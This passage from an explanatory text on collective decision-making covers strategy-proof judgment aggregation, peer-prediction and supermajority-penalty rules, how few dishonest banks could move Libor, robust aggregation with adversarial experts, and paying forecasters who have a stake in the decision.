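A judge's opinions don't determine her preferences. Dietrich and List imagine the owner of an oil company who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming, but wants the group to deny it so that his taxes don't rise. The two definitions coincide if each judge wants the committee to agree with her, meaning that she likes one result at least as much as another whenever it agrees with her on every proposition that the other does. If each result agrees with her on something that the other doesn't, she may rank them either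 way.

A non-manipulable rule is strategy-proof because, if a judge reports honestly, the committee already agrees with her on every proposition where she could make it agree by misreporting. She therefore has no reason to misreport. Conversely, a strategy-proof rule must be non-manipulable because a judge might care about only one proposition, and would then have a reason to misreport if doing so could bring the committee's view of it into line with her own.

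### Independence and monotonicity

If judges may submit any complete and consistent set of judgments, a rule is non-manipulable exactly when it meets two conditions:

- *Independence*: the committee's view of a proposition depends only on the judges' views of that proposition.
- *Monotonicity*: if the committee accepts a proposition, it still does after one more judge comes to accept it.

Independence means a judge can influence the committee's view of a proposition only by changing her own vote on it. Monotonicity means that voting against her own view can't help that view win. Together, the two conditions rule out manipulation.

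Independence is necessary. If it fails, there are two sets of submissions that lead to different verdicts on tenure even though each judge's view of tenure is the same in both. If we switch the judges one at a time from the first set to the second, some judge's switch reverses the verdict. Her view of tenure is the same in both of her submissions, so one of the two verdicts goes against it. She could have avoided that verdict by making the other submission.

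Premise-based voting is not independent. In the table, the judges' views on tenure are "yes", "no", "no", and the committee grants it. If judge 3 thought the candidate bad at both teaching and research, all three judges' views on tenure would be the same as before, but the committee would deny tenure.

Eckert and Herzberg (2009), in *It all depends on independence*, show that the two conditions together are equivalent to requiring that the committee go from not accepting a proposition to accepting it only if at least one judge does the same. They also point out that Dietrich and List's definition is stricter than one that only rules out misreporting to get a proposition the judge believes accepted, because it also rules out misreporting to block a proposition the judge rejects.

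### How the paradox produces a dictator

Conclusion-based voting is non-manipulable, but it leaves the premises undecided. Dietrich and List ask whether any non-manipulable rule can do better under these conditions:

- Judges may submit any complete and consistent judgments.
- The committee's judgments are always complete and consistent too.
- The committee can accept or reject each proposition, unless logic alone settles it.

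Their answer depends on the agenda, the list of propositions to decide. One proposition conditionally entails another if it implies the other once we add further propositions from the agenda. The added propositions must be consistent with the first proposition and with the denial of the second. For example, good teaching conditionally entails tenure because, together with good research and the university's rule, it implies tenure. An agenda is *path-connected* if a chain of these entailments leads from any proposition to any other, leaving aside propositions that logic alone settles. For a path-connected agenda, only dictatorships meet all the conditions. This result is the counterpart for judgments of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

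The proof first shows that the same groups of judges win on every proposition. Suppose a certain group wins on good teaching, meaning that the committee accepts good teaching whenever the group does. Let everyone accept good research and the university's rule, while only that group accepts good teaching and tenure. The committee then accepts good research and the rule because everyone does, and good teaching because the group does, so it must also accept tenure. The group therefore wins on tenure too, and similar steps extend the result to the whole agenda.

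The tenure table shows the problem with majorities. If judges 1 and 2 are a winning group, the committee accepts good teaching. If judges 1 and 3 are also a winning group, it accepts good research. Consistency then requires it to grant tenure, which only judge 1 supports, so judge 1 alone must be a winning group. In general, the overlap of two winning groups must also win. This is the third property of an ultrafilter, the same property that made a strategy-proof voting rule a dictatorship.

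However, the theorem assumes that judges may reject the university's rule. A real tenure committee would probably have to accept it, and then a non-dictatorial rule meets all the conditions. The committee finds the candidate good at teaching if and only if every judge does, and it decides on research and tenure the same way. Its findings are always consistent, because everyone supports tenure exactly when everyone accepts both premises. Nobody can manipulate the result, since a single judge can block a favourable finding but can't overcome another judge's objection.

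With the university's rule fixed, the agenda is no longer path-connected, because an unfavourable finding can lead only to other unfavourable findings. If judges may reject the rule, a finding of bad teaching can lead to a finding for tenure. Dietrich and List treat "tenure if and only if good at both" as false only when one side is true and the other false, so a judge who rejects it and thinks the teaching bad must support tenure. They note that the theorem doesn't cover this agenda if the rule instead describes what would follow in hypothetical cases.

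A committee can also escape the theorem by leaving some questions undecided. Suppose eleven judges vote on the two premises, the university's rule and tenure, and the committee accepts a proposition or its denial only with at least nine votes. The committee can't accept both premises and the rule while denying tenure. At most two judges would disagree with each of these four judgments, so at least three would agree with all four, but no consistent judge can do that. If eight judges favour tenure and three oppose it, however, the committee reaches no verdict on tenure.

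Simple majority voting also works if the judges can be ordered from left to right so that, on every proposition, those in favour are all on one side. The committee's judgments are then always consistent. No ordering of the three tenure judges has this property. Dietrich and List mention the hypothesis that discussion might bring a group closer to such an ordering, but a dishonest judge could still submit judgments that don't fit it.

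### Reasons and outcomes

Some judges care more about the committee's reasons than about its verdict, perhaps because its findings will set a precedent. Dietrich and List call judges *reason-oriented* if they want the committee to agree with them on the premises, whatever the conclusion. For such judges, premise-based voting is strategy-proof because a separate majority vote decides each premise. Judge 3 would then vote truthfully, even though this gives the candidate tenure.

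*Outcome-oriented* judges care only about the conclusion. Under premise-based voting, such a judge can do no better than vote "yes" on both premises if they support tenure and "no" on both if they oppose it. Each premise then passes exactly when a majority supports tenure, so the verdict is the same as under conclusion-based voting.

In the tenure case, judges 2 and 3 would both vote "no" on everything. The committee would deny tenure and find the candidate bad at both teaching and research, although two of the three judges disagree with each finding. Premise-based voting would also lose its advantage in accuracy. The eleven judges in the earlier example would be right 86% of the time instead of 92%.

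Economists often expect people to be outcome-oriented, while supporters of deliberative democracy expect discussion to make them reason-oriented. Dietrich and List treat which orientation people have as an empirical question.

### Two meanings of "non-manipulable"

When judge 3 votes against a premise she believes, she brings the committee to the verdict she thinks is correct. By contrast, an attacker in Wang and colleagues' model may know the correct answer and lead the decision maker away from it.

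Suppose a group takes a majority vote on whether emissions cause global warming. The owner of an oil company believes they do, but casts the deciding vote against it. Dietrich and List's first definition doesn't count this as manipulation, because he has moved the group away from his own opinion, so majority vote remains non-manipulable under that definition.

Their definition lets one judge change her submission while the other judges' submissions stay fixed. It compares the result with that judge's opinion and does not require that a correct answer exist. Non-manipulability under an honest set holds the correct answer and the honest reports fixed, and lets everyone else change their reports together.

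The table compares four rules for three judges who must accept the university's tenure rule. The last column assumes that each judge is independently honest with probability 0.7 and that honest judges are always right.

| Rule | Non-manipulable in Dietrich and List's sense | Honest sets protected | Guaranteed accuracy of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based voting | No | Every majority | 0.784 |
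| Conclusion-based voting | Yes | Every majority | 0.784 |
| Unanimity for each favourable finding | Yes | All three judges only | 0.343 |
| Follow judge 1 | Yes | Every set containing judge 1 | 0.700 |

Premise-based voting fails Dietrich and List's test, but a dishonest minority can't change its result. If two of the three judges are honest, they agree on both premises, and the third can't outvote them. Unanimity passes the test, but one dishonest judge can deny tenure to a candidate who deserves it.

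The impossibility theorem doesn't limit what a decision maker can guarantee against dishonest judges. She can treat each consistent combination of judgments as one possible answer, and the intersecting-family theorem then applies as before.

### Asking members to predict the vote

When a committee decides a single yes-or-no question by majority vote, members who want the group to agree with them have no reason to misport their opinions. But the majority can still be wrong if most members share a bias. Riley (2015), in *Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds*, studies whether a group can correct for this by using peer-prediction rules, in which members also predict one another's opinions.

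His example comes from a 2015 debate in which prison inmates beat a Harvard team. Suppose each of three judges favours Harvard 40% of the time when Harvard is better, and favours the inmates 90% of the time when the inmates are better. If each team is equally likely to be better, majority vote picks the better one 66% of the time. It is right 97% of the time when the inmates are better, but only 35% of the time when Harvard is.

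The organisers could instead declare Harvard the winner if its share of the votes is higher than the judges predicted on average. Judges who understand the bias expect little support for Harvard. Those who favour Harvard expect another judge to do so with probability 0.34, and the others put it at 0.22. Harvard then needs only one vote out of three to win, since 33% is higher than the average prediction of 26%. If everyone is honest, this rule is right 75% of the time.

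However, a judge who favours Harvard can help it by predicting that no other judge will vote for it, and a judge who favours the inmates can help them by predicting that every other judge will vote for Harvard. If all the judges do this, the average predicted share for Harvard equals the inmates' actual share of the votes, so Harvard wins exactly when it has a majority.

Riley proves that this problem is general. He considers rules that use no randomness and treat both answers alike and all members alike. Honesty must also be each member's best choice whatever else she believes about the others, as long as her beliefs fit her prediction. Any such rule gives the same answer as majority vote whenever all the predictions lie strictly between 0 and 100%.

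Rules that use chance can take predictions into account without giving members a reason to lie. In Riley's numerical search, the best of these rules ignored the predictions, but Riley didn't prove that using predictions can't help. Under some assumptions about the bias, the best rule tossed a coin when the vote was close.

Predictions can still help if some members are honest even when lying would serve them. Riley proposes choosing answer A if

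$$\text{share for A}+\lambda\left(\tfrac12-\text{median prediction for A}\right)>\tfrac12,$$

where λ controls how much the predictions count. For example, suppose A has 60% of the votes, the median prediction was 75% and λ is 0.8. The left-hand side is 0.40, so A loses.

The median prediction is hard to distort because strategic members pull it in opposite directions. Suppose 30 of 50 members favour A, and half the members on each side are strategic. The 15 strategic members who favour A predict that it will get no support, and the 10 who oppose it predict 100%, so the median still comes from the 25 honest members. If everyone is strategic, the rule gives the same result as majority vote. Riley reports that when half the members are honest, a simple rule combining votes with the median prediction makes 25–50% fewer mistakes than majority vote.

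The strategic members in Riley's model want their own opinions to win, but an attacker may have other aims. Suppose two of three members honestly and correctly report A, each predicting 90% support for it, and the third lies and reports B. With λ at 0.8, the left-hand side is about 0.35 whatever the liar predicts, so B wins, although a majority vote would have chosen A.

### A penalty for large majorities

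Members may also want the correct decision but differ about which mistake is worse. In *A Robust and Optimal Anonymous Procedure for Condorcet's Model*, Chwe (2008) considers a group choosing between A and B. Each member gets an independent piece of evidence that points to the better option with probability q. Everyone would agree if they knew which option was better, but some may be reluctant to choose B without strong evidence.

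Chwe measures a member's bias toward A by

$$\phi(A)=\frac{\pi(A)L(A)}{\pi(A)L(A)+\pi(B)L(B)}.$$

Here π(A) is her prior probability that A is better, and L(A) is what she loses if the group chooses B when A is better. A member who thinks both options are equally likely to be better, but loses three times as much from wrongly choosing B as from wrongly choosing A, has a bias of 3/4. An unbiased member has a bias of 1/2.

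Under majority vote, a strongly biased member has a reason to misreport. In a committee of three with q = 2/3, her report matters only if the other two disagree, and then their evidence cancels out. If her own evidence favours B, it doubles the odds of B relative to A, which isn't enough to overcome a bias of 3/4 towards A, so she reports A. In general, honesty is best for her under majority vote only if her bias is between 1 − q and q.

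Chwe's solution is the supermajority-penalty procedure. For three members with q = 2/3, it works as follows:

| Reports for A | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4/5 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/5 |

An option wins with two reports out of three, but usually loses if everyone reports it. The procedure is *incentive compatible*, which means that no member can gain by lying if the others are honest. To see why, suppose A is better. The other two members both report A with probability 4/9, disagree with probability 4/9 and both report B with probability 1/9. If a member changes her report from B to A, the average change in A's chance of winning is

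$$\tfrac49\left(-\tfrac45\right)+\tfrac49(1)+\tfrac19\left(-\tfrac45\right)=0.$$

If B is better, the first and last probabilities swap and the sum is still zero, so lying makes no difference on average, however biased the member is.

This balance depends on the value of q. If q were really 0.7, an extra report for A would lower A's chance by 0.044, so a member determined to get A would report B.

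The procedure is also inaccurate in small groups. Suppose the three members' biases toward A are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Chwe's figures, averaged over the cases where A is better and where B is better, are:

| Rule | Probability of a correct decision |
|---|---|
| Supermajority penalty | 0.533 |
| Follow the unbiased member | 0.667 |
| Best incentive-compatible rule | 0.698 |
| Majority vote, if everyone were honest | 0.741 |

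If some members are strongly biased toward each option, the supermajority penalty is the best rule for an unbiased member among incentive-compatible rules that depend only on the number of reports for each option. It works much better in large groups than in small ones. With 101 members and q = 2/3, the penalty begins at 83 reports for an option, while the better option typically gets about 67, so the penalty rarely applies and the procedure is almost as accurate as majority vote with honest members.

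In Chwe's model, committee members would all want the same option if they knew the facts. Deng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, study groups that would still disagree, such as landlords and tenants voting on a housing tax that might raise or lower rents. Each side can coordinate its votes. Under mild assumptions, if the two sides are nearly equal in size, no procedure has a stable outcome that reliably gives the larger side what it would want if it knew the tax's effect.

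### Should a rule be monotone?

The supermajority penalty is not monotone, since a third report for A cuts A's chance of winning from 1 to 1/5. Chwe (2010), in *Anonymous Procedures for Condorcet's Model*, shows that if some members are strongly biased toward A and others against it, every incentive-compatible rule that depends only on the number of reports for each option either ignores the reports or is not monotone.

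The reason is clearest when one member always wants A and another always wants B. The first will report honestly only if an extra report for A does not raise A's chance of winning on average, and the second only if it does not lower that chance, so the average effect must be zero. Under a monotone rule, an extra report for A never lowers A's chance, so the average effect can be zero only if the extra report never has any effect.

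Dietrich and List require independence as well as monotonicity. Premise-based voting is monotone if all the judges accept the university's rule, because a judge who comes to support tenure can only add votes for the premises. Judge 3 can still manipulate premise-based voting because it isn't independent.

When there are two possible answers, a decision maker facing dishonest sources loses nothing by requiring the rule to be monotone, because the rule for each maximal intersecting family is monotone. Chwe's procedure would be a very poor choice for the decision maker, because it picks the wrong answer 80% of the time when three reviewers know the correct one and all report it honestly.

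A committee with strong biases on both sides can have a monotone, incentive-compatible rule if the rule treats members differently. In Chwe's three-person example, following the unbiased member is such a rule. The best incentive-compatible rule is slightly more accurate, but it isn't monotone, because a report for A can make A less likely to be chosen. When the member biased toward A reports A and the member biased toward B reports B, A has a 3/7 chance if the unbiased member reports A and a 4/7 chance if that member reports B. Requiring monotonicity therefore lowers this committee's accuracy by at most 0.032, provided the committee knows which member is unbiased.

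## Bank submissions to Libor and other numerical reports

In the cases so far, sources chose an answer from a short list, so a decision was either right or wrong. When sources report numbers, a decision can also be slightly wrong. The best-known example is Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, which was calculated from figures submitted by banks that could profit from changing it.

### How Libor worked

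Libor was an estimate of the interest rate at which large banks borrowed from one another. Lenders and traders used it to set interest on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, describe the calculation. At about 11 a.m. each working day, every bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks. A calculation agent dropped the highest and lowest quarters of these submissions and averaged the rest, a method called a trimmed mean. Each of ten currencies had its own panel of between 6 and 18 banks. Euribor, the equivalent for the euro, had a panel of 43 banks and excluded the highest and lowest 15% of submissions. Its banks estimated the rate for a hypothetical "prime bank" instead of their own rate.

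AP's *UK Supreme Court Quashes Convictions of 2 Bank Traders* gives two reasons for false submissions. During the financial crisis, some banks submitted low rates to seem more creditworthy. Some traders also tried to influence their banks' submissions because small changes in the rate could raise their profits. Eisl and colleagues cite Deutsche Bank's calculation that in September 2008 it stood to gain or lose €68 million for each basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) that Libor or Euribor moved.

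In 2012 an American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, fined Barclays $200 million for attempted manipulation and false reporting from as early as 2005. Barclays' agreement with the US Justice Department also disclosed messages between its traders and the staff who submitted its rates. UBS settled for $1.5 billion later that year. The British government commissioned the Wheatley Review to propose reforms, but banks eventually moved to other rates, and Libor ended in 2024, according to Keystone-ATS's *La justice britannique annule les condamnations de cinq ex-traders*.

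British juries convicted several traders of conspiracy to defraud. Tom Hayes, formerly of UBS and Citigroup, received 14 years in prison, later reduced to 11, and Carlo Palombo of Barclays received four. The UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions in July 2025. Its judgment, *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), explains that a bank's borrowing rate was a matter of opinion, and that a submitter typically had to choose from a range of defensible figures. A submission was false only if it did not represent the submitter's real opinion, and whether it did was a question for the jury. The judge at Hayes's trial had instead told the jury that a submission could not be honest if the bank had considered its trading advantage at all.

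Hayes admitted asking submitters for whichever figures within the range would help his trades, but denied asking for rates they did not believe. The court said there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted him, but prosecutors decided against a retrial. In October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five more former Barclays employees, whose lawyers argued that their juries had received almost identical instructions. According to AP's *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed*, the investigation had led to nine convictions and 11 acquittals.

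### How far sixteen banks can move the average

With sixteen banks, the agent dropped the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the middle eight. Suppose the honest submissions are 4.01%, 4.02% and so on up to 4.16%. The middle eight run from 4.05% to 4.12%, so Libor is 4.085%.

Now the bank at 4.01% submits 4.20% instead. The agent drops this figure for being too high, but it takes up one of the four places at the top, so the bank at 4.13% now counts towards the average. The bank at 4.05% takes the lying bank's old place at the bottom and no longer counts. Libor rises by one basis point, to 4.095%.

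If the banks with the lowest honest rates are the ones that lie, the results are as follows:

| Banks submitting very high rates | Submissions that count | Libor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.05% to 4.12% | 4.085% |
| 1 | 4.06% to 4.13% | 4.095% |
| 2 | 4.07% to 4.14% | 4.105% |
| 3 | 4.08% to 4.15% | 4.115% |
| 4 | 4.09% to 4.16% | 4.125% |
| 5 | 4.10% to 4.16%, and one false rate | No upper limit |

The agent drops only the four highest submissions, so a fifth false one enters the average. If all five banks submit 6%, Libor rises to 4.364%, and if they submit higher rates, it rises further.

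A bank's influence also depends on its honest rate. The bank at 4.08% can raise Libor by only 0.625 basis points. The four banks with the highest rates can't raise it at all on their own, but they can lower it by submitting very low rates.

### Estimates from real submissions

Eisl and colleagues made a similar calculation with real submissions for three-month loans from January 2005 to June 2012. For each day, they raised the lowest one, two or three submissions to match the highest and recalculated the rate. They compared the trimmed mean with an ordinary average, the median, and a random draw from the submissions that remain after trimming. The average changes, in basis points, were:

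| Rule | Banks lying | Australian dollar Libor | US dollar Libor | Euribor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 1 | 1.46 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | 1.13 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Median | 1 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Random draw | 1 | 1.11 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary average | 3 | 3.28 | 1.88 | 0.97 |
| Trimmed mean | 3 | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.54 |
| Median | 3 | 3.82 | 1.14 | 0.27 |
| Random draw | 3 | 3.48 | 1.46 | 0.54 |

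Larger panels were harder to move. The Australian panel had seven or eight banks for most of the period, the US dollar panel had 16 to 18, and at least 37 banks submitted to Euribor each day. The financial crisis made manipulation easier because submissions were further apart. Three banks could move US dollar Libor by an average of 0.16 basis points before July 2007 and by 2.15 afterwards.

The median was usually the hardest to move. In the sixteen-bank example, one lying bank moves the median and the trimmed mean equally, by one basis point, because the submissions are evenly spaced. Real submissions must usually have been closer together near the middle. On some days, though, a bank could move the median more than the trimmed mean. On 29 June 2012, the seven Australian dollar submissions were 3.90%, 3.99%, 4.00%, 4.00%, 4.01%, 4.02% and 4.03%. If the lowest bank had submitted 4.03%, the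 trimmed mean would have risen by 0.8 basis points and the median by 1.

Eisl and colleagues cap false submissions at the highest real one, which is the only reason the median also appears to do worst when three Australian banks collude. With seven banks, three very high submissions move the median to the highest honest rate but no further. The ordinary average and the trimmed mean have no such limit, because each includes at least one of the false submissions.

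The estimates start from the recorded submissions, some of which may already have been false. Eisl and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove manipulation from the submissions alone, because honest banks also moved up and down the ranking from day to day. Investigators relied on emails and telephone calls instead.

### When the median is strategy-proof

Suppose five housemates share a thermostat. They want 17, 18, 20, 21 and 23 degrees, and each prefers temperatures closer to their own ideal. If they all report honestly and set the thermostat to the average of their requests, they get 19.8 degrees. The one who wants 23 can ask for 39 instead, which raises the average to 23.

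If they use the median, they get 20 degrees, and her request for 39 changes nothing. In general, suppose the median is m and someone wants a lower number. If she reports m or less, the median stays at m, and if she reports more, it either stays there or rises, which is worse for her. The same reasoning applies to someone who wants a higher number, so the median is strategy-proof.

A group also cannot misreport in a way that benefits all its members. To bring the median below its honest value m, at least one person who wants m or more must report less than m, and that person ends up worse off. The whole group could still benefit if the others paid that person.

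The trimmed mean is not strategy-proof. If the housemates drop the highest and lowest requests and average the other three, they get 19.67 degrees. The housemate who wants 20 can get exactly 20 by asking for 21.

Hervé Moulin's 1980 theorem covers all *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each person has an ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that voters may rank the outcomes in any order, whereas no housemate here would rank both 17 and 23 above 20.

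Moulin also described every strategy-proof rule that treats people alike and uses only their reported ideal points. Each rule takes the median of the reports and a set of fixed numbers. For example, if the housemates include four fixed requests for 18 degrees with their own five, the thermostat stays at 18 unless they all want it warmer or all want it cooler.

A trader whose contracts gain when Libor rises also has single-peaked preferences, but his ideal rate is far above any realistic one. If Libor were the median of the banks' submissions, no submission from his bank would serve him better than a very high one. Like the app developer who praised his own malware, he would be revealing the outcome he wants, although Libor was supposed to measure banks' borrowing costs.

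### A limit on the error

The median still limits the damage that dishonest sources can do, whatever result they want. If fewer than half the sources are dishonest, the median stays within the range of the honest reports.

To prove this, suppose first that the number of reports is odd. At least half of them are at or below the median. Fewer than half are dishonest, so at least one report at or below the median is honest, and the median can't be lower than the lowest honest report. Similarly, at least half are at or above the median, so it can't be higher than the highest honest report. If the number of reports is even, the median is the average of the two middle ones. At least half the reports are at or below the lower one and at least half are at or above the higher one. By the same argument, the lower one can't be below the lowest honest report and the higher one can't be above the highest,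 so their average is also between the lowest and highest honest reports.

The limit is tighter when few banks lie. With 15 banks, at least eight submissions are at or below the median. If three banks lie, at least five of those eight are honest, so the median is no lower than the fifth-lowest honest submission. By the same reasoning, it is no higher than the fifth-highest honest submission.

The trimmed mean also stays within the range of the honest submissions as long as there are no more dishonest banks than submissions dropped at each end. With sixteen banks, it stays in that range with up to four dishonest banks, and the median does so with up to seven.

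Under the strong assumption of honesty, all honest reports are the same number, so the median is exactly right, and therefore non-manipulable, whenever a majority of reports are honest. When honest reports differ, it may be impossible to guarantee the exact answer even with one liar. Suppose three banks submit 4.01%, 4.02% and 4.03%, one of them is lying, and the decision maker wants the average of the two honest rates. That average could be 4.015%, 4.02% or 4.025%, depending on which bank is lying, and she cannot tell which from the submissions. Her best choice is 4.02%, which is wrong by at most half a basis point.

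This limit is less useful the further apart the honest reports are. Between 2005 and 2012, the highest and lowest submissions for US dollar Libor were about 12 basis points apart on average, but the gap was more than 100 around the time Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. The limit also does not prevent what Hayes admitted to, which was seeking a favourable figure within the range of defensible rates.

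### Honest experts who can be wrong

In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) study a mix of honest experts who make mistakes and adversaries who can report anything. Suppose a decision maker wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow, and each expert reports "yes" or "no". The decision maker knows how likely an honest expert is to be right, but not how the experts' mistakes are related. Up to k of the n experts are adversaries, who know the truth and the honest reports and can collude. The decision maker uses the number of "yes" reports to estimate the probability of rain.

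Guo and Kong judge her rule by its *regret*, the difference between her expected error and that of someone who sees only the honest reports and knows how their mistakes are related. They look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. They don't use the largest possible error because it can't distinguish good rules from bad ones if the experts might know nothing.

If the error is the distance between her forecast and the truth (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), the best rule is a trimmed mean, provided there aren't too many adversaries. She drops k "yes" reports and k "no" reports and averages the rest. If x experts said "yes", her forecast is

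$$f(x)=\frac{x-k}{n-2k},$$

or 0 if x is less than k, and 1 if x is more than n − k.

Suppose there are 100 experts, ten of them adversaries. Honest experts are right 80% of the time, and rain is as likely as not. The smallest worst-case regret is then 0.225. The worst case occurs when the honest experts make their mistakes together and the adversaries always report the wrong answer:

| Truth | Probability | Honest "yes" reports | Adversaries' "yes" reports | Total | Forecast |
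|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.775 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 1 |
| Rain | 0.225 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| No rain | 0.775 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| No rain | 0.225 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 1 |

(The probabilities are given separately for each kind of weather.) Someone who knew this pattern and saw only the honest reports would never be wrong, because each number of honest "yes" reports occurs in only one kind of weather. The decision maker can't always be right, because she sees a total of 10 or 90 in both kinds of weather.

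With these numbers, the trimmed mean is optimal if at most 37.5% of the experts are adversaries. Above that, she does best to ignore all the experts. If honest experts are right only 60% of the time, the limit falls to one in six. It reaches one half, the usual limit for majority vote, only if honest experts are always right.

Adding more experts doesn't reduce the regret if the proportion of adversaries stays the same. Even with no adversaries, the regret in this example would be 0.2, the error rate of a single expert, because the experts, unlike Condorcet's jurors, might all make the same mistakes.

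The decision maker also has to know roughly how many adversaries there are. If she drops five reports of each kind in the example, the worst-case regret rises from 0.225 to about 0.256. If she drops 15, it rises only to 0.240, so she does better to overestimate the number of adversaries than to underestimate it. (Guo and Kong's printed formula for this gives k′ − k where it should have k − k′, with k′ being her estimate. As printed, it would make an ordinary average look better with adversaries than without.)

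If large errors matter more and she minimises the squared error, her best forecast in the example ranges from 0.225 to 0.775 instead of from 0 to 1. To calculate it, she has to know how accurate the honest experts are. If she knows neither their accuracy nor the prior probability of rain, she can do no better than always forecasting 0.5.

A single adversary can make the reports useless if the experts report probabilities and may differ in how much they know. Suppose one honest expert knows for certain whether it will rain, and the other honest experts know nothing and report 50%. An adversary can claim to be certain of the opposite, and the decision maker can't tell which of the two to believe.

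Guo and Kong also tested the rules on image classifiers. They trained 100 models, each on 20,000 images drawn at random from a set of 50,000, to decide whether an image belonged to a particular class, such as cats. They then added adversaries that either reported the opposite of the honest majority or answered at random. Against adversaries that reported the opposite, majority vote and a randomised version of the trimmed mean were both right about 96% of the time, compared with about 98% for a single model trained on all 50,000 images. Following one randomly chosen model was much less accurate, especially with many adversaries.

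When they measured squared error, their rule generally did best, with majority vote close behind, but an ordinary average did better when there were only a few random adversaries. On most images, most of the models were right, so the experiment did not test the pattern of shared mistakes that makes the worst case so bad. The 96% may also be less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time if the test images were spread evenly over the ten classes.

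### Paying reporters who have a stake

If sources lie for profit, a decision maker may be able to pay them to tell the truth. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) gives the example of a city that asks experts how likely a severe storm is before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. An expert with ties to a construction company may overstate the risk, and one who owns property near the planned barriers may understate it.

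The city can pay the experts for the accuracy of their forecasts. Suppose it asks ten experts and plans to spend $100 million multiplied by the average probability of a storm that they report. It has $1 million for payments, so it can offer each expert $100,000 minus $100,000 times the square of the forecast's error. An expert with no stake in the decision then does best by reporting honestly.

Suppose one expert earns 0.1% of what the city spends. If he overstates the probability by δ, spending rises by $10 million × δ, which earns him $10,000 × δ. His expected payment falls by $100,000 × δ². He does best with δ = 0.05, which earns him an extra $500, reduces his expected payment by $250, and makes the city spend $500,000 too much.

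In general, if the city's spending changes by ℓ when the average forecast goes from 0 to 1, payments of this kind lead to excess spending of

$$\frac{\gamma\,\ell^2}{2\beta n},$$

where γ is the experts' total stake per dollar spent, β is the budget for payments and n is the number of experts. This assumes that all the stakes push in the same direction and that no expert would need to report a probability above 1. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no system of payments and decisions can do much better in the worst case. The error is always at least of the order of γℓ²/βn, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Whenever experts have a stake and the decision depends on their reports, no finite budget can rule out manipulation.

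The city can reduce the error by paying more, asking more experts or making its spending depend less on their forecasts. Halving ℓ reduces the error by three quarters, but it also makes the city respond less to a real danger. Adding experts without raising the budget leaves less money for each, and Wüthrich and colleagues point out that the experts may then put less effort into their forecasts.

Some decisions depend on the forecasts only within a range. For example, the city might spend nothing if the average forecast is below 20% and the full amount if it is above 40%. Wüthrich and colleagues propose an *adaptive-payment mechanism* that concentrates the rewards for accuracy where the decision is most sensitive to the reports. For a family of such decisions, they show that the mechanism's error is close to the smallest possible.

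Bribes are easier to guard against than stakes the experts already have, because the briber has to pay for them. In the model, a construction company promises experts a share of everything the city spends, including what the city would have spent anyway. Suppose honest reports would lead the city to spend $20 million, and the company earns 5% of any spending. A budget of more than $1.25 million for the payments described above makes even a small bribe cost the company more than it gains, so the company offers none and the city gets honest reports.

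Paying banks for accurate Libor submissions would have been difficult. A bank that stood to gain €68 million from a single basis point would have needed very large payments to outweigh that gain. The payments also require an outcome to compare with the report. The city eventually finds out whether there was a storm, but when lending between banks dried up during the crisis, there were often no loans to compare with a bank's submission. Eisl and colleagues want banks to report their actual transactions to a central database, which would at least let regulators check submissions when banks did borrow.
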